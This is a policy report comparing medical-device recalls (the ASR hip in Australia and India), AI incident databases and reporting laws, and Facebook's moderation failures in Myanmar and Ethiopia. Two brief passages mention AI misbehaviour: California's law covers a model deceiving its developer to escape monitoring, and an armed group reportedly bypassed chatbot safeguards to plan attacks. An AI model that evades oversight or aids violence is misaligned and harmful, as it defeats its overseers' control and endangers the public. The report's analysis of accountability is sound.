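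Phone surveys would be less useful for detecting harm from AI than they were for digital credit. The digital credit surveys revealed late repayment because it was common and borrowers knew about it. If a chatbot harms one user in 10,000 each year, a survey of 3,000 users would probably include no victims, and any it did include might not know that the chatbot was responsible. A survey could still measure how many people follow AI advice about medicines and how many know where to complain.

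The largest difference is whether a regulator has a local operator it can contact. Safaricom was a Kenyan company with a large business to protect, and it asked the central bank for permission before launching M-Pesa. That gave the central bank a chance to demand records and safeguards even though Kenya had no payments law. A health ministry could set similar conditions for the charity, such as requiring it to keep the chatbot's conversations and produce them when a clinic suspects an overdose. But if a parent puts the same question directly to a foreign company's general-purpose chatbot, the service may have no local operator, and its developer may never have asked anyone in the country for permission.

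## Incident reporting: the record of medical devices and of AI

A country could require a developer to report the harm its model causes there, even if the developer never asked for permission to operate. Makers of medical devices have long worked under similar rules, which are part of *post-market surveillance*, the collection and analysis of evidence about a product's safety after it goes on sale. AI has no full equivalent, though public databases and a few laws serve some of the same purposes.

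### From a report to a recall

Suppose an artificial hip comes loose too early. A surgeon, a patient or the manufacturer sends the regulator a report with the implant's model and lot number. The regulator's staff code the report with a standard label such as "loosening", so that "the cup moved" and "implant unstable" end up in the same category. They also merge duplicates, since the surgeon and the manufacturer may both report the same failure.

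Analysts then search for a *signal*, a pattern suggesting that the product may be at fault. A common method compares proportions. If 40 of the 200 reports about this hip mention loosening (20 percent), compared with 500 of the 10,000 reports about other hips (5 percent), the ratio is 4. A ratio that high justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a fault, because a newspaper story about one loose hip can prompt surgeons to report others like it.

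Investigators examine artificial hips that surgeons have removed, check the factory's records and estimate how often the implant fails. If the fault is real, the manufacturer recalls the product, or the regulator orders it to. Besides stopping sales, someone has to trace the people who already have the implant, so that doctors can monitor them and operate again if necessary.

Voluntary reports are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate because they don't show how many devices surgeons have implanted. Suppose one artificial hip has 50 reported failures in 10,000 implants and another has 20 in 1,000. The second has four times as many reported failures per implant, but it would look safer to someone who saw only the reports.

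A *registry* solves this by recording every implant operation and every *revision* (an operation to replace a failed implant) across many surgeons' patients. Suppose an ordinary hip implant fails within five years in 2.5 percent of patients and a bad one in 12 percent. A surgeon who gives 20 patients the ordinary implant has about a 9 percent chance of seeing two or more failures, so two failures are weak evidence of a bad implant. In a registry with 1,000 patients for each implant, the ordinary one would have about 25 failures and the bad one about 120, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

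A registry also works when nobody suspects the implant. Surgeons record every operation in the same way, so the first three steps of the detection chain are routine. But a registry that measures failure by revisions misses patients whose implants fail but who never have a second operation. In a country where many people can't afford one, a bad hip implant could have a low revision rate.

### How Australia's registry caught the ASR hip

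The ASR was an artificial hip made by DePuy, a subsidiary of the US company Johnson & Johnson. Its metal ball and socket could wear quickly, releasing particles that inflamed and damaged the surrounding bone and tissue. DePuy sold two versions, one for hip resurfacing and one for conventional total hip replacement. *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011) describes how Australia's joint registry identified the problem. The later dates for Singapore come from *Recall of medical devices*, a notice from the country's regulator, the Health Sciences Authority.

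| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | DePuy introduces the two versions in Australia |
| 2006 | Australia's registry publishes concerns about the resurfacing version |
| 2007 | The registry reports that its revision rate is more than twice that of all other resurfacing hips combined |
| 2008 and 2009 | The registry identifies both versions as outliers |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both versions in Australia |
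| March 2010 | DePuy warns health professionals in Singapore that revisions are higher than expected |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide, including in Singapore |

The registry's early warnings about the ASR hip proved correct. By 2011, its data showed that 13.6 percent of the conventional ASR hips and 11.1 percent of the resurfacing ones had needed revision within six years. After the first 18 months, the conventional version's revision rate was nearly five times that of the comparison hips. Graves credits the warnings with reducing the use of the ASR in Australia and making it the first country where the device was recalled.

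Even with a registry, three years passed between the first published concerns and the withdrawal, which was voluntary. Surveillance was also making up for weak checks before sale, since Australia did not require clinical evidence that a new hip was safe or effective.

The worldwide recall took another eight months. DePuy attributed it to new data from the registry of England and Wales, which showed that about 12 percent of the resurfacing hips and 13 percent of the conventional ones needed revision within five years, according to Healio's *DePuy recalls ASR Hip System due to revision rates* (2010). By then about 93,000 people had received an ASR. Australia's findings had been public since 2006, so regulators elsewhere could have acted on them earlier, but a published warning protects patients in other countries only if someone there is responsible for following it up.

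### Tracing patients in India

About 4,700 of those patients were in India, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Australia had 5,577, so India had nearly as many patients whose results could have revealed the fault, depending on how early they had their operations. If 12 percent of the Indian patients needed a revision within five years, as in England and Wales, that would be about 560 people.

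The evidence behind the recalls came from Australia and from England and Wales, not from India. According to Scroll.in, an expert committee appointed by the Indian government later found that the company had not told the national regulator how many patients had the hip, what adverse reports it had received, or how many repeat operations had followed. The company declined to comment at the time because it had not seen the committee's report. If the committee was right, the regulator could not have calculated the hip's failure rate.

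The recall then depended on finding the patients, but by 2017 only 882 of the 4,700, or 19 percent, had been traced. The total came from the company and may be too low. Scroll.in reports that a petition to India's Supreme Court alleged more than 15,820 patients. In 2010 DePuy began a worldwide programme to pay for revision surgery, but operations under it started in India only in 2013, according to another Scroll.in report. The recall did little for patients whom nobody had traced, especially those without symptoms. DePuy Orthopaedics (2010) had recommended yearly monitoring for them too, but they had the least reason to contact a doctor themselves.

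Compensation took longer. In 2013, Johnson & Johnson agreed to US settlements worth an estimated $2.47 billion for around 8,000 claimants, as The Wire's *Johnson & Johnson Under Fire for Hiding Key Facts* reports. That averages about $309,000 each. The Indian committee said that the company had not offered Indian patients the same terms and was treating reimbursement of medical costs as if it were compensation.

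In 2018, the Indian government approved a formula, which the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *CDSCO Report on Faulty Hip Implants* (2019) sets out:

Compensation in rupees = 2,000,000 × *R* × *F* / 99.37 + 1,000,000

Here *R* rises with disability, from 1 for patients who are 20 to 30 percent disabled to 2.5 for those at least 50 percent disabled. *F* falls with age, from 228.54 at 16 to 99.37 at 65 and over. A 45-year-old with a 35 percent disability would receive about 6.1 million rupees, or $85,000 at the 2018 exchange rate. Awards ranged from about $42,000 to $171,000, so even the highest was little more than half the US average. Lower incomes in India may explain some of the difference.

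Johnson & Johnson had said it would work with the government on compensation, but by February 2019 it was challenging the committee's report in the Delhi High Court. In December 2024, more than 14 years after the worldwide recall, the health ministry appointed a new panel to decide how much patients should receive, according to The Pioneer's *Union Health Ministry determines compensation for patients* (2024). Foreign registries had detected the problem, but India still needed its own records, officials and courts to trace patients and secure redress.

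### What AI incident databases contain

No country has a registry that follows everyone who takes an AI system's advice. The broadest records of AI harm are public databases that rely heavily on the press. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect cases from news in several languages, and its six-month average had reached 326 a month by January 2026. These increases could reflect more harm, more press interest in AI, or both.

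Between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries averaged about 1.3 percent of the incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2 percent of those in the AI Incident Database (Iradukunda, 2026, *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*), though Africa has about 18 percent of the world's people. If Africans used AI half as much as the world average, and harm rose in line with use, Africa would account for about 9 percent of incidents. Low use could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, especially in the OECD monitor.

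The AI Incident Database has a higher share of African cases than the OECD monitor, even though Stanford HAI describes the database's coverage as skewed towards English-language media. This is possibly in part because its editors scan African news outlets and fact-checking services. The OECD monitor probably adds more African cases each year because it is much larger. If the average shares held at recent volumes, it would add about 50 a year, compared with 15 in the AI Incident Database. A country's share of a database therefore depends partly on how the database gathers its cases.

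The dosing error would enter either database through the press only if the family or a nurse told a reporter, the reporter established that a chatbot was involved, an editor published the story, and the people running the database found it. A deepfake of a politician needs fewer of these steps because it is public from the start, and a reporter can investigate it without a complainant. This probably explains why most African incidents in the databases involve deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda suggests that harms inside less visible institutions, or spread thinly over many people, are likely to go unreported.

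A small number of contributors also shape the record. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that seven submitters had filed more than 70 percent of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024. One of the seven was a label for anonymous submissions. Reporting was voluntary and unrewarded. The news outlets that supplied the most reports, led by the *Guardian*, were all American or British.

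A second public database, AIAAIC, had 905 entries. It attributed 46.9 percent of them to the United States and 2.3 percent to India, which has more than four times as many people. Some of that difference must reflect where companies build and use AI, but we can't tell from the sources how much. A few active submitters in Lagos or Delhi could change these percentages considerably even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

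### Which countries require reports

A legal duty to report could reveal harms that never reach a journalist. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for such duties in the European Union and 19 countries. None of these jurisdictions hosts a developer of the most advanced models, so the study leaves out the United States and China. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks.

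Eight of the twenty countries had no law requiring serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI to be reported: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Several of these are rich. France and Germany had no such national law either, but EU law applies there.

A reporting duty is enforceable only if it specifies who receives the report, what kind of harm requires one, how soon it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, and 19 of them have no consequence for failing to report. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

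India's 2025 guidelines propose a national AI incident database, and Kenya's 2025 strategy commits the government to creating a reporting channel. Neither was operating when the study was done, so neither had a record of incidents to learn from. India has also extended an existing channel for cybersecurity incidents to cover attacks that use AI, with a six-hour deadline. But that channel would not cover the dosing error, because nobody broke into anything and the chatbot never went offline.

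India's proposed database would deliberately carry no threat of penalties. That could encourage companies to report embarrassing mistakes, but it gives companies that prefer silence little reason to report. The European Commission has kept its fines while trying to make companies less afraid to report. Its reporting template for the most advanced models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

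The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information about what governments had set up, so it can't show how many harms those arrangements catch.

### Do EU and Californian duties cover harm abroad?

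Many countries depend on models from companies that operate under EU or Californian law. If those laws required companies to report harm anywhere in the world, they could partly make up for the lack of reporting requirements in other countries.

| | EU: high-risk AI systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What requires a report | Death, serious harm to health and other serious incidents | Serious incidents | "Critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly |
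| Where the harm must occur | In an EU member state, as the text implies | Not stated | Not stated |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for some large-scale harms | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | Usually the national authority | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |

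The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI, such as credit scoring and recruitment, as high-risk. Companies that supply these systems must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state "where that incident occurred", according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. If the incident occurs in Kenya, there is no such member state. The text doesn't expressly exclude harm abroad, but a company could reasonably conclude that it has nobody to report to. That conclusion is less reasonable for one class of companies, which a 2026 amendment requires to report directly to the AI Office.

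Even within the EU, the dosing error might not count as a reportable incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats hospitalisation as serious harm and includes harm that AI causes indirectly, for example by misleading a doctor. But it excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors. A company could argue that the mother chose the wrong spoon, and the charity could reply that anyone who spoke the language would have expected the confusion. If the chatbot counted as a medical device, its supplier would instead have to report physical injuries under medical device rules.

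The EU's duty for general-purpose models is more promising because it does not mention where the harm occurs. It applies to models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires developers to track and report "relevant information about serious incidents". A death in Kenya would fit those words. But the same article concerns systemic risks "at Union level", so a developer could argue that a harm confined to another continent is outside its purpose, and the Commission or a court would have to settle the question.

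A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Signatories agree to monitor news stories, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties clear ways to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also investigate the root cause and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A Kenyan nurse could therefore start the process by writing to the developer. But developers monitoring the press and the databases would miss the incidents those sources miss, and the nurse would first have to suspect that the chatbot was at fault.

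California's law is almost the reverse of the EU's rule for high-risk systems, since it has no geographical limit but covers very few harms. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
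- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, acted without human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evaded control. A chatbot that poisoned 100 children through separate conversations would not qualify. The false murder tip in Philadelphia, which injured nobody, would not qualify either.

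The law also does little to get reports to other countries. Officials may send them to California's legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the state must publish an anonymized annual summary that omits trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. A developer that discovers an imminent danger to life must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority might be a foreign one.

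Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and the law does not limit this to Californians. But officials must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's. A report about wrong doses would also still fall outside the definition.

Neither law clearly requires reporting of the failures most likely to occur in the places this report describes. The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models comes closest, but how much it helps depends on whether "serious incidents" includes those outside Europe.

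### One model in many countries

A report from a country with weak detection can warn other regions because, as Iradukunda points out, many of the models people use in Africa are available worldwide. One example is a July 2026 report that the armed group Boko Haram had bypassed safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to help plan attacks and design weapons. People elsewhere could try the same techniques on those models. Similarly, people who speak an African language in London or Paris could receive the same unsafe answers as speakers in Africa.

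Correcting AI can also be much faster than recalling an implant. DePuy could not repair a hip inside a patient, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the model's answers for every user at once. How much a report helps depends on how general the fault is. A fix for the word "spoon" in one language helps speakers of that language everywhere, and might prompt the developer to check other languages with the same ambiguity. If the fault is in the charity's instructions to the model, correcting it may help nobody else.

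Some AI systems are more like implants. If a clinic runs a downloaded model on its own computer, a faulty copy stays in use until someone replaces it. The developer may not know the clinic exists, much as the Indian regulator did not know how many patients had an ASR implant. These clinics often have poor internet connections, so they may also be the last to hear about a correction.

AI is also harder to investigate because a chatbot can keep the same name while the developer changes the model behind it, whereas an implant has a fixed design and a lot number. Two complaints a month apart may concern different software. If an investigator repeats the mother's question and gets the right answer, the developer may have fixed the fault, or the model may have answered differently this time. A useful report therefore needs the date, the exact wording and, if possible, the model version, and the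 developer needs to keep the old version available.

The EU's rules address part of this problem. In draft guidance, the European Commission warns that software updates, overwritten data and changes to logs can make an incident impossible to reconstruct. A company must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This need not delay an urgent correction. The charity could save a copy of the system and its logs, notify the authorities and switch off dosing answers the same afternoon.

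The evidence needed for an AI registry is also split between organisations. Australia's registry recorded which artificial hip each patient had received and whether it had failed. With the dosing chatbot, the charity or developer has the conversations, while clinics know what happened to the children. Poison centres could supply some of the missing information by asking every caller where the dosing instructions came from, though linking the answers to particular conversations would raise privacy problems.

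Some faults may also affect several companies' models, for instance because the companies trained them on much of the same text. If three chatbots all confuse the same spoons, each developer might receive one complaint and treat it as an isolated mistake. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample covers only what the reporting organisation controls. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a body responsible for combining reports from different developers, so the three complaints could remain separate.

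## Warnings that go unanswered: social media in Myanmar and Ethiopia

A company can receive reports of harm and still change nothing if it is unable or unwilling to act. From 2013, researchers and local groups told Facebook that people in Myanmar were using it to spread hatred of Muslims, especially the Rohingya minority. Starting in 2017, some 700,000 Rohingya fled an army crackdown. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had been too slow to respond. Its parent company, Meta, faces similar accusations in a Kenyan court over Ethiopia's civil war.

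Unlike Facebook, whose users write the posts, a chatbot writes its own answers. But in both cases a distant company controls the software, and millions of people may use it in a language few of the company's staff can read.

### Myanmar comes online

In 2012, only 1.1 percent of Myanmar's people used the internet. The next year the government let two foreign companies compete with the state phone operator, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Operators attracted customers by letting them use Facebook without paying for data, and for many people it was the only site they used. Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar in 2015 and 18 million by 2018, but no employees there.

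Reuters traced a series of warnings to the company:

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, tells a Facebook vice president about online hate speech | He refers her to Facebook's internet-access project and two other officials |
| March–December 2014 | Matt Schissler, a researcher, describes fake accounts and false rumours, and activists supply examples | Facebook removes a page whose title promises genocide against Muslims |
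| July 2014 | After a false rumour and deadly riots, the government asks a consultant to contact Facebook | Facebook eventually agrees to take reports by email |
| March 2015 | Schissler speaks to more than a dozen employees at Facebook's headquarters | No specific response is known |
| May 2015 | David Madden, who founded a technology hub in Yangon, gives a talk there too | Madden says the company "didn't take the necessary steps" |

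Most of these accounts come from the people who gave the warnings, and Facebook did not comment on Callan's meeting. But its policy director for the region, who had attended Madden's talk, told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond".

Ordinary users had more trouble than these well-connected people. For years the form for reporting a post was in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. In one case, someone posted a photograph of an aid worker with a comment calling him a traitor, and an activist reported the photograph. Facebook replied that it broke no rules. It took six weeks of complaints before an employee explained that the activist should have reported the comment instead.

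Even the United Nations struggled to get a response from Facebook about posts that called for the killing of a human rights worker (The Intercept, *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder*, 2018).

### From one reviewer to 99

Facebook relied on people to judge the posts that users reported, but for years it had hardly anyone who could read them. The figures up to mid-2018 come from Reuters, and the number of reviewers in the last row comes from *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, by Facebook's product policy manager (Warofka, 2018).

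| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Active users | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | not given | – |
| Early 2015 | 2 | not given | – |
| Later in 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | about 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | about 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | about 20 million | about 200,000 |

The June 2018 figure covers only the team at Accenture, a contractor. In April 2018, Facebook had another three Burmese speakers in Dublin. There is no count for 2016 or 2017, when the army carried out its main attacks on the Rohingya.

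Former reviewers for the region said they had each judged 1,000 or more items a day, which allows less than 30 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. At that pace, the four reviewers in 2015 could have handled about 4,000 posts a day. If one user in 1,000 had reported a post each day, the reviewers would have received about 7,300 reports a day. Facebook says it does not set quotas.

Before the contractor hired Burmese speakers, its staff in Manila reviewed posts from Myanmar in English. One of them told Reuters that when hate speech was in a language they didn't understand, they said so and left the problem to Facebook.

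### Software that could not read Burmese

Automated tools, which might have made up for the lack of reviewers, worked badly in Burmese, partly because of how phones stored the text. Most computers use Unicode, a standard that gives every character its own number. Most people in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font that assigns many of the same numbers to different characters. The same insult could therefore be stored in two ways, and a filter that searched for one would miss the other. Warofka writes that the lack of a single standard also made it harder for users to report posts.

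Facebook's translation tool also handled Burmese badly. In August 2017, a user wrote in Burmese that people should kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims) they saw. Facebook translated this into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech. But in 2018, Reuters and a human rights centre at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims on Facebook, some of which had been online for six years.

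Filters also failed by removing too much. In 2017 Facebook's software removed every mention of "kalar", a slur that was originally a neutral term for foreigners, according to Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*. A filter like this also deletes posts that object to the slur. Telling these uses apart would have required someone who knew the language.

### What changed in 2018

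In March 2018 the head of a UN fact-finding mission said social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar's crisis (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). When US senators questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in April, he promised to hire dozens more Burmese speakers. He also apologised to six Myanmar groups after crediting Facebook's systems with catching messages that the groups themselves had reported.

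The mission published its main findings on 27 August and called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide. It described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", as CyberScoop reported, and judged the company's response "slow and ineffective", though it said this had improved in recent months. The same day, Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief, the military's television network, and dozens of pages and accounts. Together they had almost 12 million followers.

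Facebook had also commissioned an assessment from BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people there. When Facebook published the assessment in November, Warofka wrote that the company agreed it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence".

The assessment has a narrower scope than this admission suggests. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) states that it is neither an audit nor an investigation of human rights violations, and that judging how well Facebook carried out its policies was outside its scope. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argues that news outlets reported the assessment as a confession partly because of Warofka's note, and that the findings give a different picture.

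By then Facebook had a dedicated team for Myanmar and had begun removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence. It had also stopped offering Zawgyi to new users as an interface language. It reported that, of the hate speech it acted on, it had found 63 percent before any user complained, up from 13 percent in late 2017. That is an improvement, but the percentage covers only the posts Facebook acted on, about 64,000 in the third quarter of 2018, and doesn't account for any hate speech it missed.

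BSR recommended keeping copies of removed posts because they can be evidence of crimes. According to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), the UN mission expressly cited only a Facebook statement as evidence for two findings bearing on genocide. Facebook preserved data from the accounts it removed, and by August 2020 it had begun giving some of it to UN investigators.

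### How Facebook ranked countries

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents that showed how the company divided its attention between countries. The Verge reported that the company had sorted countries into tiers for protecting elections in 2020. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, with "war rooms" that monitored activity continuously. Most countries were in the bottom tier, where staff looked at election material only if a moderator passed it on.

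The New York Times reported that another of the documents allotted the United States 87 percent of the budget for time spent classifying misinformation. North America had only about 10 percent of Facebook's daily users, so the company was planning to spend roughly 60 times as much time per user there as elsewhere. Facebook replied that the 87 percent figure was incomplete because it left out independent fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside the United States.

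Facebook knew about the danger in Ethiopia. CNN reported that the company had placed the country in its highest tier for risk of conflict, and that an internal report in March 2021 warned that armed groups were using the platform to incite ethnic violence. Yet Reuters, citing internal documents, reported that in 2020 Facebook had no automated tools for finding hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages. The company said in 2021 that it had since added them.

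Outsiders had warned Facebook too. Nearly a year before the war began in November 2020, the UN's expert on freedom of expression urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for Ethiopian civil society groups to report dangerous posts. In *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing posts. She attributes this to the company's fear of lowering a measure of user engagement that it had introduced to increase its profits.

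Meta says it invests heavily in moderation and works with partners who have local expertise. Some of those partners in Ethiopia say Meta was complacent about the posts they reported. One recalled Facebook staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". These groups could report posts through a dedicated channel, but they had no power over Meta's decisions.

### The killing of Meareg Amare

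Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in northern Ethiopia and a member of the Tigrayan minority. In October 2021, Facebook posts falsely accused him of helping a Tigrayan rebel group and gave his location. Commenters called him a snake, and some urged others to act quickly. His son, Abrham Meareg, reported two posts, but Facebook had not removed either when gunmen shot Meareg Amare outside his home on 3 November, according to an article by the campaign group Global Witness on allAfrica.

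Amnesty International concluded in October 2023 that Meta's failures had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans during the war. Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that Amnesty's report called on the company to compensate victims.

Abrham Meareg had already sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. The other petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who worked for Amnesty and received threats on Facebook, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They want Meta to hire enough moderators in the relevant languages, stop promoting incitement and apologise. They also want funds totalling £1.8 billion for victims, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025).

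Meta argued that the court had no jurisdiction because Meta had no employees in Kenya, the harm happened elsewhere and Facebook's terms of service require disputes to go to US courts. On 3 April 2025 the High Court refused to dismiss the case. Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025) explains that the two sides disagreed about the facts linking Meta's conduct to Kenya, which the judge said only a trial could settle. The judge also referred the case to a panel of at least three judges.

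Meta then went to the Court of Appeal. In mid-2026, Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the claimants, described a hearing in Nairobi in *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* and said a result was months away. On 12 November 2026, the High Court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence. Nearly four years after Meareg sued, no court had tried his claims.

The case is connected to Kenya largely because a contractor, Sama, had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi. Sama stopped that work in March 2023, three months after Meareg sued. If a court's power over a foreign company depends on such an office, hiring local safety staff exposes the company to lawsuits it could otherwise avoid. An AI developer could serve Kenyans from abroad without employing a moderator in the region. The Kenyan government may not push for jurisdiction either, since Gathimba argues that it has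 effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

### Did Facebook cause the violence?

There is strong evidence that Facebook carried incitement, knew about it, and left much of it online, and good evidence that people planned some of it. A later UN inquiry examined 37 pages with no visible link to Myanmar's army and found hate speech on 30 of them, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). Many of the pages it studied shared creators and administrators.

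It is much harder to show how many attacks would not have happened without Facebook. In 2012, when almost nobody in Myanmar was online, riots in Rakhine State killed scores of people and displaced 140,000. The army that attacked Rohingya villages in 2017 had its own commanders and plans. Facebook posts could still have made the campaign easier by increasing public support for it, but nobody has measured that effect. According to Silicon Republic, the UN mission itself said that an independent inquiry should examine how far posts had led to violence.

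The link is easier to see in Meareg Amare's case because the posts named him, gave his location and appeared shortly before his death. But the men who killed him followed him home from the university, so they may have found him without Facebook. To show that the posts caused the killing, the court would need evidence about the killers, such as whether they had seen the posts. Meta's records could help settle the separate claim that Facebook's algorithm promoted the posts.

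Whether Meta responded adequately doesn't depend on these answers, because a company that learns of a credible threat against a named person can judge the danger at the time, without knowing whether anyone will carry out the threat.

### Why so little money went to Burmese

Facebook could easily have afforded more reviewers. The contractor's staff in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month, so paying 99 of them would have cost at most $1.2 million a year. Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion.

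Facebook earned little from its users in Myanmar. In the last quarter of 2017, it reported average revenue of $26.76 per user in the United States and Canada and $2.54 in Asia-Pacific, and the average in Myanmar was probably lower still. If a company divided its safety budget in proportion to revenue, it would spend more than ten times as much per user in the United States and Canada as in Asia-Pacific, even though a filter for Burmese hate speech costs about the same to build however rich or poor its users are.

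Facebook probably had only four reviewers in 2015 because leaving the posts online cost it almost nothing. Its users had no comparable site to move to, and no court or regulator in Myanmar had made it pay for the harm. Myanmar's army was producing the incitement that an army in another country might have investigated. Low revenue alone doesn't explain the number of reviewers. Even if each user in Myanmar had brought in only 50 cents a year, the total would have been about $3.7 million, three times the pay of 99 reviewers.

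The same company has had much more to lose in the United States. In August 2026 it settled claims by a group of states that its products harmed children. It agreed to change its products and pay $11.66 billion, plus up to $5.02 billion more under certain conditions, according to Clyde & Co's *Meta’s Multi-State Social Media Addiction Settlement* (2026). A one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $11.66 billion would justify paying 99 Burmese reviewers. The agreement changes little for Meareg because its requirements concern American children, according to *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world* (2026).

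The pattern has exceptions. Facebook put India and Brazil in its top tier for elections, although their users brought in far less revenue than American users did. It put Iran in the second tier, even though Iran's government blocked Facebook. The size of a country and the political risk of a scandal must therefore have mattered as well as revenue. Facebook had also hired some Burmese speakers before the pressure of 2018, but the counts for 2016 and 2017 are missing, so the number cannot be determined. Still, the record supports the view that a market with many users and little revenue tends to get little safety spending until somebody outside the company makes neglect damaging to it.

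Spending that depends on outside pressure can also fall when the pressure changes. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would drop its fact-checkers in the United States. He said that this would reduce censorship and that he would work with President Trump.

### Would AI developers do better?

AI developers can cover another language much more cheaply than Facebook could. A modern language model learns many languages at once, so a developer doesn't have to build a separate system for Burmese. The developer can also use the model to translate complaints and sort them by urgency, which would have helped the English-speaking reviewers in Manila.

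The tests in South Asian languages described earlier showed that safeguards do not transfer reliably from one language to another, and a model that confuses antibiotics with insecticides could mistranslate a complaint about that error. Speakers of each language therefore still have to check the results. Two reviewers for each of 100 languages would cost $2.4 million a year at the pay of Facebook's contractors. Specialists such as doctors would cost more, but a leading developer could afford them too.

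There is little public evidence of what developers spend. No leading AI company is known to publish how many speakers of Amharic, Burmese or Hausa work on the safety of its models. EU law requires the largest social media platforms to publicly report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Meta must report the number for Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not for Amharic, which has tens of millions.

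OpenAI's IndQA, released in November 2025, fits the pattern from Facebook. It tests how well models understand Indian languages and culture, and OpenAI worked with 261 experts to write its 2,278 questions in 12 languages. This is a serious investment in languages that developers have often neglected, but it went to a country that OpenAI noted was ChatGPT's second-largest market. The questions cover subjects such as food, law and religion but not medicine, so they would not reveal a dosing error. A single test can't show how OpenAI divides its safety budget.

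AI developers' incentives to fix safety failures may be stronger than Facebook's in one way and weaker in another. Dangerous advice makes a chatbot a worse product, whereas an angry post can keep people on Facebook for longer. But the developer pays for the computing power behind every answer, and users who pay nothing and see no advertisements bring in no revenue to cover it, so extra safety work for them adds to the developer's loss.

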